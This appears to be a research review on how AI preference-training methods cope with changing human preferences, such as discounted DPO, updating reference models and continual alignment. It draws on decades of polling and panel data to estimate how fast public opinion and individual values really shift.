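When the two reward models disagreed on every pair and the switch came at step 81, four fifths of the data reflected the opposite of the new preferences. DPO learned the old preferences, while NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy. The accuracy gap reached 20 percentage points when the switch was late and most labels changed. When no more than 70% of the labels changed, the two methods did about equally well.

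Another experiment replaced a score for helpfulness with a score for safety. The two often conflict, for example when someone asks how to rob a shop. NS-DPO did better than DPO after abrupt switches, and by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. For these data, however, Son and colleagues gave labels from before the switch at most about one hundredth of full weight by calculating $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a real developer would first have to detect.

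NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences didn't change, even though discounting wastes data in that case. The standard formula for weighted samples makes 10,000 comparisons with $\gamma = 0.95$ equivalent to about 3,900 with equal weights. That was apparently enough, but it might not be for a smaller dataset.

These results show that discounting helps a language model ignore outdated labels. They are weaker evidence about preferences that are still changing, because the gradual changes all ended before about the last third of the data, which was then fully up to date. Under steady drift, even last week's comparisons are slightly wrong.

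### When the reference model is out of date

NS-DPO gives less weight to old comparisons but keeps the same reference model. Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATLAS* that a fixed reference model becomes a problem when preferences move far from its behavior.

Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives the old favourite 99% of the time, and people now prefer the other answer by one point. With $\tau = 1$, the formula for the best penalised model multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e$, which raises its probability from 1% to only 2.7%. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. It would lose almost a full point on every question, so total regret would grow in proportion to the number of questions. The bound for NS-DPO doesn't include this loss, because it compares the trained model with the best model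 under the same penalty.

Jeon and colleagues' method, EvoDPO, updates the reference model between phases of training. In the example, if each newly trained model becomes the next reference, the better answer reaches 60% after five phases and 99.6% after ten. EvoDPO accepts a new reference only if it scores better than the current one and differs from it by no more than a fixed amount. But small changes can add up, so this doesn't limit how far the model moves from where it began. A moving reference therefore weakens the penalty's protection against exploiting mistakes in the feedback.

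The theory covers a simplified version in which the set of answers is finite, scores are linear, the best answer always leads by some minimum margin, and the developer knows the variation budget $V_T$. The learner estimates preferences from a window of the last $W$ comparisons. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, its total regret is of order

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + W V_T$$

which is the same trade-off as in the restart calculation. The best window again gives $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$. In other words, updating the reference removes the extra loss, and the usual cost of tracking remains.

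Jeon and colleagues also write that a fixed reference can cause a bias that grows linearly under drift, but they offer this as an interpretation of their theorem, which covers only a reference that moves. The two-answer example shows how this can happen as drift turns a good reference into a bad one. It also shows that drift isn't strictly necessary, because a badly chosen reference would cause the same loss with a fixed target.

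The experiments provide little evidence on whether language models can be trained to follow drifting preferences. A small language model wrote programs for four tasks, and the "preferred" program in each pair was the one with the higher score, so there were no human preferences to follow. On the task closest to the theory, a bandit problem with drifting rewards, the fixed and moving references had the same average regret of 0.5023 over ten runs. On a physics problem, however, moving the reference reduced the error from 0.0018 to 0.00035.

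### Changes within one conversation

People can also change what they want within minutes. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they love spicy food and ten turns later mentions a stomach ache. A chatbot that keeps recommending curry is following a preference that no longer applies. Retraining would be far too slow to keep up with such changes, so the model has to learn in advance how to treat older messages.

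Liao's method, DZ-TiDPO, does this in two ways. During training, it gives more weight to recent turns and relaxes the penalty for departing from the reference model on older ones. When the model is in use, the method also reduces the model's attention to earlier messages. Attention determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. By default, each turn of distance multiplies the attention weight by about 0.94 before the weights are rescaled, so the weight halves in about 11 turns. The developer's instructions at the start of the conversation are exempt from this reduction.

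During training, the weight of old messages also decays faster when the user's latest message closely resembles an earlier one. This assumes that a changed preference will resemble the original, as "I don't love X" resembles "I love X". Liao acknowledges that resemblance is an imperfect sign of conflict. Repeating an old preference would also speed up the decay. Mentioning a stomach ache might not, even if the user had earlier said they love spicy food, because the two messages share few words.

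Liao supports DZ-TiDPO with an informal argument that a good answer depends partly on content and partly on recency, and with tests on two models of about 4 and 7 billion parameters. Liao trained the models on long chats spread over several sessions to prefer the current reply to one from earlier in the chat. Another AI model judged the results, and DZ-TiDPO won more comparisons than the alternatives. Some old information, such as a nut allergy, should persist, and Liao reports that the method preserves long-term recall of facts.

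*HorizonBench* (2026) tests a related ability over a simulated six months. It generates users whose preferences change after life events, and includes the original preference among the wrong answers. This distinguishes models that never identified the preference from models that identified it but missed the update.

### Learning new preferences without forgetting

Retraining a model on new preferences can damage abilities that people still want, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as the number of points by which a model's average score on a set of general benchmarks falls after preference training. This average can hide damage, since a gain in coding may cancel out a loss in mathematics.

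Continual alignment is the attempt to update a model's preferences repeatedly without such losses. The survey of updating methods by Chen and colleagues describes a common objective, which in its simplest form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$$

The first term is the loss on current preferences, and $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far the model has moved from earlier aligned versions. COPR, for example, keeps the model close to the best policies from earlier stages, and CPPO reweights reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability. *LifeAlign* (2025) adds a long-term memory of earlier preferences.

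Models trained on new tasks need some protection against forgetting earlier ones. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods for teaching a model one language task after another. Without protection, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 points from its peak, compared with 9 points under the most stable method. Unlike drifting preferences, though, the correct answers to these tasks did not change over time.

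When preferences change, a model should forget some of the old ones. If people reverse their views completely, a model that follows them perfectly will fail every test based on the old views, which will score as total forgetting on the usual measures. A large $\lambda$ would prevent this forgetting by keeping the model out of date. NS-DPO has a formula for $\gamma$, but this objective contains no measure of drift, so the developer can't use it to calculate how large $\lambda$ should be.

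Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where a model loses good behaviour it once had, from conflict, where old and new norms are incompatible. They find that most current methods address only forgetting. They think one promising direction is to keep safety constraints in frozen parts of the model and update other preferences in small added modules. Someone would still have to decide which preferences to freeze.

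A single discount factor has the opposite weakness. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison that is 60 steps old has less than 5% of its original weight, whether it concerns a passing fashion or instructions for making a bomb. If developers collected most of their safety comparisons early on, NS-DPO could weaken what the model learned from them, even if people's preferences about safety had not changed. A separate discount factor for each topic might help, but developers would then have to estimate the drift in each.

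### Tests with real people

The NS-DPO experiments use simulated drift. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a drift-aware training method on human preferences that really changed over time, though several studies come close.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on the old ratings, with DPO or a personalised version of it, to the original model and to one that had only a description of the user in its prompt.

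So preferences recorded two years earlier were still useful. But the training also made the models wordier and more flattering. People tend to reward both traits in short tests, and these general tastes may last longer than opinions on particular subjects. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on fresh ratings for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much less useful the old ones had become.

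In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose among people who voted repeatedly, so a changing audience can't be the whole explanation. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

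The choice of training method depends partly on whether drift changes how users rank answers or only the standard they hold them to. Suppose two answers deserve 5.5 and 4 out of 10, and a user's minimum standard rises from 5 to 6. The user's verdict changes from "the first is better" to "both are bad", but the ranking stays the same. A method that learns which answers are acceptable would receive contradictory labels for the first answer. DPO would still receive consistent data, because it uses only the ranking. Discounting old comparisons would then discard data that was still correct. Even if average preferences stay flat, particular tastes could change in ways that cancel out, such as users coming to dislike long answers on some topics and like them on others.

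Old reward models often predict new comparisons poorly, but this isn't good evidence of drift either. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on commercial chatbots, old reward models were about 55 to 60% accurate on later batches of ordinary chat comparisons. But the report describes the labels from different periods as consistent, and the batches may differ in other ways, such as the conversations they contain.

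How well informed a comparison is may matter more than its date. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as booking a trip, and collected 71 second ratings over two weeks. When participants revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, and they attributed this to checking the facts or reconsidering their options, not to the passage of time. NS-DPO would give the two ratings almost the same weight if they were only a few days apart, even though the second is better informed.

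Keswani and colleagues trained models on people's repeated choices in the kidney study. For the least stable participants, the models' errors mostly grew with time since training, but Keswani and colleagues didn't test whether discounting older choices would help. The PRISM participants have now given judgments two years apart, so researchers could test this directly by training models on both sets, with and without a discount on the older one, and asking the same people to compare the results.

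## How fast do public opinion and values move?

Researchers have tested drift-aware training only on simulated changes, so the best evidence on the speed of real drift comes from opinion polls. For decades, pollsters have asked new samples of the public some questions in much the same words. Few of these questions are about chatbots, but the answers show how fast public opinion can change.

### Most opinions move slowly

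In 1982 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 613 questions about government policy that pollsters had asked Americans more than once since 1935. About half showed no significant change. About half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 percentage points.

A change can be real without being statistically significant. If two polls of 1,500 people each cover an issue that splits the public evenly, their results have to differ by about 3.6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Opinion could drift by half a point a year for seven years without producing such a difference.

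Opinion surveys detect more change the longer they run. The General Social Survey (GSS) has interviewed representative samples of American adults since 1972. *Conservative Weather in a Liberalizing Climate* (Davis, 1979) reviewed 160 GSS questions over five years and judged about half to be constant or changing too little to detect. *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (Smith) found no significant change in 34% of 137 GSS questions over an average of 15 years. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) examined 283 opinions, behaviours and other characteristics that the GSS had tracked for at least 20 years, and found that all of them had changed significantly, either from year to year or between people born at different times.

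Most of these changes were small. On average, the year of the survey and a person's year of birth together explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. Where opinion followed a steady trend, Smith found that it moved by an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of such trends were faster than 2.5 points a year. In a separate set of 455 trends between 1936 and 1985, the steady ones averaged 1.3 points a year. These averages leave out questions on which opinion didn't move. Counting those questions as zero would lower the 1.1 figure to about 0.6.

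Most of the changes were in a liberal direction. Hout called an answer liberal if self-described liberals were more likely to give it. The most recent generations were more liberal than the earliest on 60% of the outcomes and more conservative on 5%. Among people born at the same time, answers became more liberal on 48% and more conservative on 11%. The remaining outcomes had no political lean or no clear trend. A model trained on American opinions from the 1970s would therefore make mostly conservative errors today, so its errors would not cancel out across topics.

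### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can shift because younger people replace older ones or because people change their minds. Davis compared the first process to the climate and the second to the weather.

A simple calculation shows why replacement is slow. If people remain in the adult population for about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 leaves it each year and a young adult takes their place. Let $g$ be the gap in support between the people who enter and those who leave. Then

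$$\text{drift per year} \approx \frac{g}{60}$$

A 30-point gap in support between people entering the population and those leaving it shifts overall support by half a point a year. Even if everyone entering supported something that everyone leaving had opposed, support would rise by only 1.7 points a year. Any faster trend means people are changing their minds, unless migration is altering the population.

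Replacement is also fairly predictable, because most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are alive now and pollsters can already interview many of them. For example, in the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within generations after that, so almost all of the trend toward acceptance came from replacement. People born after 1954 hold much the same views as those born that year, so the trend should fade out as the older generations die. This forecast fails if people change their minds.

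To separate the two processes, Hout predicted each answer from survey year and birth year, then checked how much worse the prediction became when he left one of them out. The table gives the results for four questions. Each score is the square root of the share of variation explained, so a score of 0.2 means 4% of the variation is explained.

| Question | Added by year of birth | Added by survey year |
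|---|---|---|
| Is premarital sex wrong? | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Should gay couples be able to marry? | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Should marijuana be legal? | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Do you have confidence in the press? | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Year of birth mattered more for 195 of the 283 outcomes, or 69%. For some of them, this overstates the role of generational replacement, because people's answers also change as they age. For example, the largest generational differences were in whether someone had retired, which depends mostly on age. No method can fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, since any two of them determine the third. But Hout found clear signs of an age pattern in only 25 outcomes.

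### Same-sex marriage

The rise in US support for same-sex marriage is one of the fastest sustained changes in public opinion on record. When Gallup first polled on the question in March 1996, 27% of Americans said the law should recognise such marriages. According to Gallup (2026), support reached 71% in 2022, an average rise of 1.7 points a year.

Support fell from 42% in May 2004 to 40% in 2009, then rose to 70% by 2021. That rise, averaging 2.5 points a year, was too fast to come only from younger generations replacing older ones, so many people must have changed their minds.

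Single polls were a poor guide to the trend. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 44% in May 2010 to 53% in May 2011, then fell to 48% seven months later. Earlier questions in a poll may also have affected the answers. In 2004 and 2005, Gallup found support of 37 to 42% when it had asked about gay rights first, and 28 to 39% when it had not. A pollster who switched formats could have mistaken the difference for several years of drift.

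Support has fallen since 2023, from 71% to 69%, then 68%, and then 65% in May 2026. Each drop is within the margin of error, and the total drop of six points is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce between two such polls. But all three changes were declines, and the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026.

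An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) attributes most of the fall in support for same-sex marriage to Republicans. Their support fell from 49% in 2023, according to Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*, to 37% in 2026, or four points a year. Among Democrats it was still 87%. But support among independents fell from 76% in the Gallup (2025) survey to 67% a year later, more than twice the drop among Republicans in that year. Each group contains only a few hundred people, so one year's change may be noise. A party's average can also change because people switch parties, even if nobody changes their view of marriage.

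Some people must have turned against same-sex marriage, because generational replacement can't explain the fall in support. Support is 78% among adults under 35 and 52% among those aged 55 and over, so replacement should still be adding roughly 0.4 points a year. Extending the trend from 2009 to 2021 would have given a forecast of about 82% support in 2026, which is 17 points too high.

### Abrupt changes

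Finland had stayed out of the NATO military alliance for decades when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Reuters' *Majority of Finns now want to join NATO* (2022) reports that 53% supported membership in a poll that began the day before the invasion, compared with 20% in another poll two years earlier. Support in the same polling series rose from 53% to 62% in March and 76% in May, according to Brink News' *Finland's Support for NATO Soars*. This 23-point rise took three months, while a typical steady trend in the General Social Survey would take about 20 years to move as far.

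Polls by the Finnish Business and Policy Forum (EVA), which has asked about NATO membership every year since 1998, also show the shift. EVA's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022) reports 60% in favour that spring. RFE/RL's *Finnish Support For NATO Membership Rises To 78 Percent, Poll Shows* gives EVA's November figure as 78%, so support did not fall back after the initial shock.

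Other abrupt shifts have been temporary. In 1978, 28% of Americans said the government was spending too little on defence. The figure rose to 60% in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran, but by 1982 it had returned to its earlier level. A developer watching feedback in 1980 would have seen a large, genuine change of opinion, with no way to know it would last about two years.

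Smith collected the 36 largest changes in the GSS, out of about 2,600 comparisons between surveys one or two years apart. The largest was a 27-point rise in confidence in the military during the 1991 Gulf War. Smith attributes 14 of the changes mainly to events such as wars and scandals, and ten to the way the survey was carried out. For example, confidence in education appeared to shift by about 18 points between 1974 and 1975 because the surrounding questions had changed. So when user ratings change suddenly, a developer should first check whether the rating form has changed.

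Events change the opinions only of people who hear of them. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in January 1973, approval of abortion rose by an average of about six points across the six situations the GSS asked about. Smith notes that the rise occurred only among the 85% of respondents who knew of the decision.

### Opinion about AI

The longest directly relevant survey series began only in November 2021, when Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, started asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording changed slightly in December 2022 and has stayed the same since.

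In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as the year before. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, a rate of 22 points a year. It has barely moved since, and in June 2026 it was again 52%. The average over the whole series is a little over three points a year, but nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023.

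The overall line has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | −12 |
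| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −2 |
| All adults | 52% | 52% | 0 |

In 2023, young adults were much less worried than people in their fifties and early sixties, but three years later they were more worried. A system that tracked only the national average would have detected no drift.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. This is a forecast rather than a preference, but it could affect what people want from AI.

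### Why an average drift rate misleads

Drift is concentrated in a few issues and a few periods. The table compares the speed of several changes.

| Opinion | Period | Share who agree | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal (US) | 1987–2018 | 17% to 67% | 1.6 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (US) | 1996–2022 | 27% to 71% | 1.7 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal (US) | 2023–2026 | 71% to 65% | −2 |
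| More concerned than excited about AI (US) | Dec 2022–Aug 2023 | 38% to 52% | 22 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (US) | 2023–2026 | 52% to 52% | 0 |
| Immigration should decrease (US) | 2020–2024 | 28% to 55% | 7 |
| Immigration should decrease (US) | 2024–2025 | 55% to 30% | −25 |
| Finland should join NATO (Finland) | Feb–May 2022 | 53% to 76% | about 90 |

Public opinion on some of the most contested issues hardly changes. Hout ranked 283 outcomes by total change, and abortion came 237th and gun regulation 251st. An issue's prominence in the news is therefore a poor guide to how often a developer should check opinion on it.

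Reversals make the problem worse. In the immigration series from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the share of Americans who want less immigration rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 29% in 2026. The net change over six years is one point, but the yearly changes, regardless of direction, add up to 53 points, or about nine a year. Some of that is sampling error, but most comes from two yearly changes of 14 and 25 points. The regret bounds depend on this total movement, because a system that had followed opinion until 2024 would then have had to follow it back down.

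Even opinion on abortion has moved more than its low rank suggests. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds that support differs little between American generations, but that it became more conservative in the 1980s and around 2000, and more liberal in the 1990s and in the years up to 2022. In Davis's figures, support for allowing a married woman to have an abortion because she wants no more children rose from 40% to 48% in 1973 and was back at 40% in 1978.

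Some reversals don't require anyone to change their mind. Gallup asks whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level, so the answer depends on what people think the present level is. *Beyond the Thermostat*, by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose policy runs from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and Democratic governments set it at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters want policy to the left of 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first third says the government should do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third joins them, so the share rises from 33% to 67% even though every voter wants the same policy as before.

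A similar effect probably contributed to the swing on immigration. The share of Republicans who wanted less of it fell from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, and Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* points to the change of president, fewer illegal crossings and new political messages. But views of immigration itself changed too. The share of all Americans who called it a good thing rose from 64% to 79% in 2025, then slipped to 73% in 2026. That question doesn't mention the current level of immigration, so the thermostat can't fully explain the change.

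Coggins and colleagues expect opinion to swing back and forth like this on issues where the two parties consistently oppose each other. On other issues, they expect it to stay constant or to change permanently after something like a successful social movement. Their example of lasting change is attitudes to gay people, but the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage doesn't fit that view well. The fall began under a Democratic president and continued under a Republican one, so it doesn't fit the thermostat pattern either.

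### Are countries moving together or apart?

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about the same values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They put 40 questions on a common scale, calculated each country's average, and measured how much the averages differed between countries.

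The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 values. It grew most for questions about personal freedom, by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. The result also holds for the 18 countries that took part at least five times, so changes in which countries took part don't explain it. However, neighbouring countries have become more alike, and the spread stopped growing in the last few survey rounds for the values that diverged most.

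The average of two countries can barely move while their values diverge, as happened with Australia and Pakistan. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The average of the two countries fell by two points, from 35.5% to 33.5%, while the gap between them grew from 7 points to 31. A company that trained one model for both countries could keep it matched to the average and still suit each country less well over time.

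National averages also hide differences within countries. The psychologists Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, in a study summarised by the London School of Economics. More educated people tended to have more Western values. For example, Russians with a degree had values much closer to those of Americans than Russians with little education did. If chatbot users are better educated than their compatriots, national surveys may exaggerate how much users in different countries disagree. The comparison does not show whether educated people's values are converging over time.

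The speed of change on a given issue also varies between countries. According to *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence*, a study of attitudes in Scotland, acceptance of abortion in Britain has increased by 39% since 1983, and acceptance of homosexuality by 50%. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, acceptance of abortion rose by about a point a year in Britain, while American opinion on it mostly went back and forth. A drift rate measured in one country may therefore be of little use in another.

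### From policy to chatbots

None of these surveys measures how people want an AI assistant to behave. Someone may become more worried about AI in daily life and still want the same answer to a tax question. Even people who disagree about immigration may all want a chatbot to summarize the debate neutrally.

There appears to be no long-running data on assistants' behaviour to compare with the GSS, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. The closest substitute is voting data from Chatbot Arena, where "both are bad" verdicts rose at a rate of about 20 points a year, faster than almost any trend in the GSS. But the data cover only 15 months of rapid progress in AI, and users' choices between models showed no such trend.

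Older surveys show a similar pattern. Davis followed American opinion on 11 areas of government spending from 1973 to 1978. Support for military spending rose sharply and support for several social programmes fell, but the order of priorities hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first and last rankings. An AI system trained on comparisons between options may therefore be less exposed to drift than the changes in support suggest.

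The thermostat effect also complicates feedback about assistants. A user who always wants answers of about 200 words will ask for shorter ones if the assistant writes 300, and for longer ones if an update cuts them to 100. The requests reverse even though the preference hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this confusion by asking people which of two fixed answers, one long and one short, they prefer. Repeating the same pairs with a new sample of users every year would produce a series like those pollsters have long kept on marriage and defence.

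## How much of the change in people's answers is real?

Most opinion polls question different people each time, so they show how far the public has moved but not who changed their mind. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again. Some people give a different answer the second time, and some of those go back to their first answer the third time.

People can change their answers without changing their preferences. They misread questions and click the wrong button. Some have no opinion but choose an answer anyway, because they want to be helpful or don't want to look ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse suspected in 1964 that many people were answering without an opinion, after finding that their answers on some policy issues had little relation to those they had given months earlier. Others see reasons for different answers, and their choice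 depends on which reason occurs to them first.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that all this also happens when people rate AI answers, especially on questions about values. People also choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, although only the wording differs.

### Two models of a changing answer

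The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how people answer a repeated question. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and add the effect $v_t$ of whatever has happened since:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency $U$, and current influences push each answer away from it only temporarily:

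$$y_t = U + v_t$$

Answers can vary equally widely under the active updating and settled dispositions models, but changes last only under active updating. Researchers therefore need at least three interviews, or waves, to tell the models apart. Suppose someone scores a policy 2 out of 10 in the first wave and 6 in the second. Active updating predicts a 6 in the third wave, because the old answer no longer matters. Settled dispositions predict a 4, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good evidence of the same fixed tendency.

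Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\left[\varphi y_2 + (1-\varphi) y_1\right]$$

The value of $\varphi$ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and approaches 1 if people update and answer without error. The other number, $\beta$, measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and is close to zero when people answer almost at random.

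### Three interviews over four years

Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS also interviewed three groups of Americans three times each, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour and found no evidence of updating for 75 of them (about 40%). Most values of $\varphi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6, so an answer from two years ago predicted a person's current answer only slightly better than one from four years ago.

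One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If people's dispositions were settled, about half of those 257 (129) should have repeated their new answer in the third wave, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude from this difference that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had a lasting change of view.

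That is probably an underestimate. If $x$ people changed for good and the rest split evenly, then $x + (257 - x)/2 = 147$, so $x = 37$, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% of people for most questions and below 5% for all of them. Even if the true figures are twice as high, most changed answers did not reflect a lasting change.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Behaviour that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun, also showed updating. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest $\varphi$. In the group whose first two interviews fell before and after a change of president, $\varphi$ was 0.95, while in the group interviewed only under Barack Obama it was 0.57.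 The wording was the same, but people were judging a different administration. Satisfaction ratings of a chatbot can shift for the same reason if the developer changes the chatbot between ratings.

Age made a clear difference on 22 questions, and on 14 of those, younger people updated more. For political ideology, for example, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30.

The method can't detect a change in which everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs the shift and $\varphi$ stays the same. A developer who trains one model for everybody would most want to know about this kind of drift.

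In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the test with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. They analysed each group of interviewees separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and group. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three groups only for the questions about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question helps check the method because a gun stays in a home until somebody removes it, so changes in the answer should tend to last.

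This second test is less independent than its size suggests, because it uses the same questions and people. Smaller samples also make rare changes harder to detect. Vaisey and Kiley point out that neither method can measure what share of people changed.

### Longer panels find small but lasting changes

Four years may be too short to see people change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six surveys from five countries, and some of the surveys had followed the same people for decades. In Lersch's model, each person's answers follow a straight line with its own starting point and slope, plus fluctuations from year to year. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112 and a model of active updating for none.

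Lersch concludes that new experiences over the life course can permanently change people's views. This fits other research on events such as entering a new social role, but the model detects only the trends, not the events behind them. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a scale where people typically differ from the average by 2 points, that is 0.14 points.

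With enough people and enough years, researchers will find some lasting change on almost any question. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, therefore ask how much people change instead of whether they do. They applied Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven surveys and divided the variation in answers into three parts:

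| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
| Lasting change within people | 3–8% |
| Temporary fluctuation and error | 22–37% |

When fluctuation and error are excluded, lasting change made up about 9% of the remaining variation for the median question and at most 26% for any question. The share differed greatly even between questions that both showed updating, such as confidence in the press (16%) and confidence in religious leaders (5%). It also tended to rise when the researchers followed the same question for longer.

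On more than 80% of the GSS questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation in answers among college graduates than among other people. A developer whose raters are mostly graduates may therefore underestimate how much other users change.

The sizes of these parts also show why a low $\varphi$ is weak evidence that few people change. Suppose everyone's true position takes a random step between waves. Let $q$ be the variance of a step and $r$ the variance of the noise in an answer, both measured relative to the variance between people's true positions in the first wave. The regression then gives

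$$\varphi = \frac{q + r + qr}{q + 2r + qr}$$

Going by the table, noise is often about half as large as the stable differences, so this example uses $r = 0.5$. If each step has a variance of $q = 0.1$, the result is 0.57, well within the range Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions, even though everyone in the example keeps changing. Their data rule out large lasting changes in most people on most topics, but not slow drift in many people at once.

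### The kidney-allocation study

In surveys of this kind, people answer again after years, but people who train AI systems may judge similar cases several times in a week. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is the most detailed test of such closely spaced judgments. Each choice was between two hypothetical patients who could differ in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the analysis covers only those 404. Their sessions were about two days apart on average.

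Each session contained 60 choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new random order each time so that people would not recognise them. Two cases were fairly easy, since seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two others, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. The last two were the most complicated, with four features favouring each patient.

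On average, people departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time. This is more than it sounds, because the study counts whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. Someone who saw a case six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, not 50%.

People were less consistent on difficult cases, where the two patients had similar scores in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the person's other answers. They were also less consistent when they used many features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take these links as a sign that instability is not just random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the link with difficulty even for someone whose preferences never change, because choices are less predictable when the scores are close.

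Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well that person's models agreed across sessions. They then split people at the median on each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, but began with more |
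| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with shifting weights |

People in the last group may have kept changing their minds, but noisy answers also produce different fitted models from one session to the next, because 60 choices are few for estimating eight weights. The study's measure of shifting weights is a running total, so it can only rise.

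Models predicted this group's answers least accurately. Models trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the group that was stable on both measures. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse than the individual ones in every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone gives an unusual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 20% of the time on that case.

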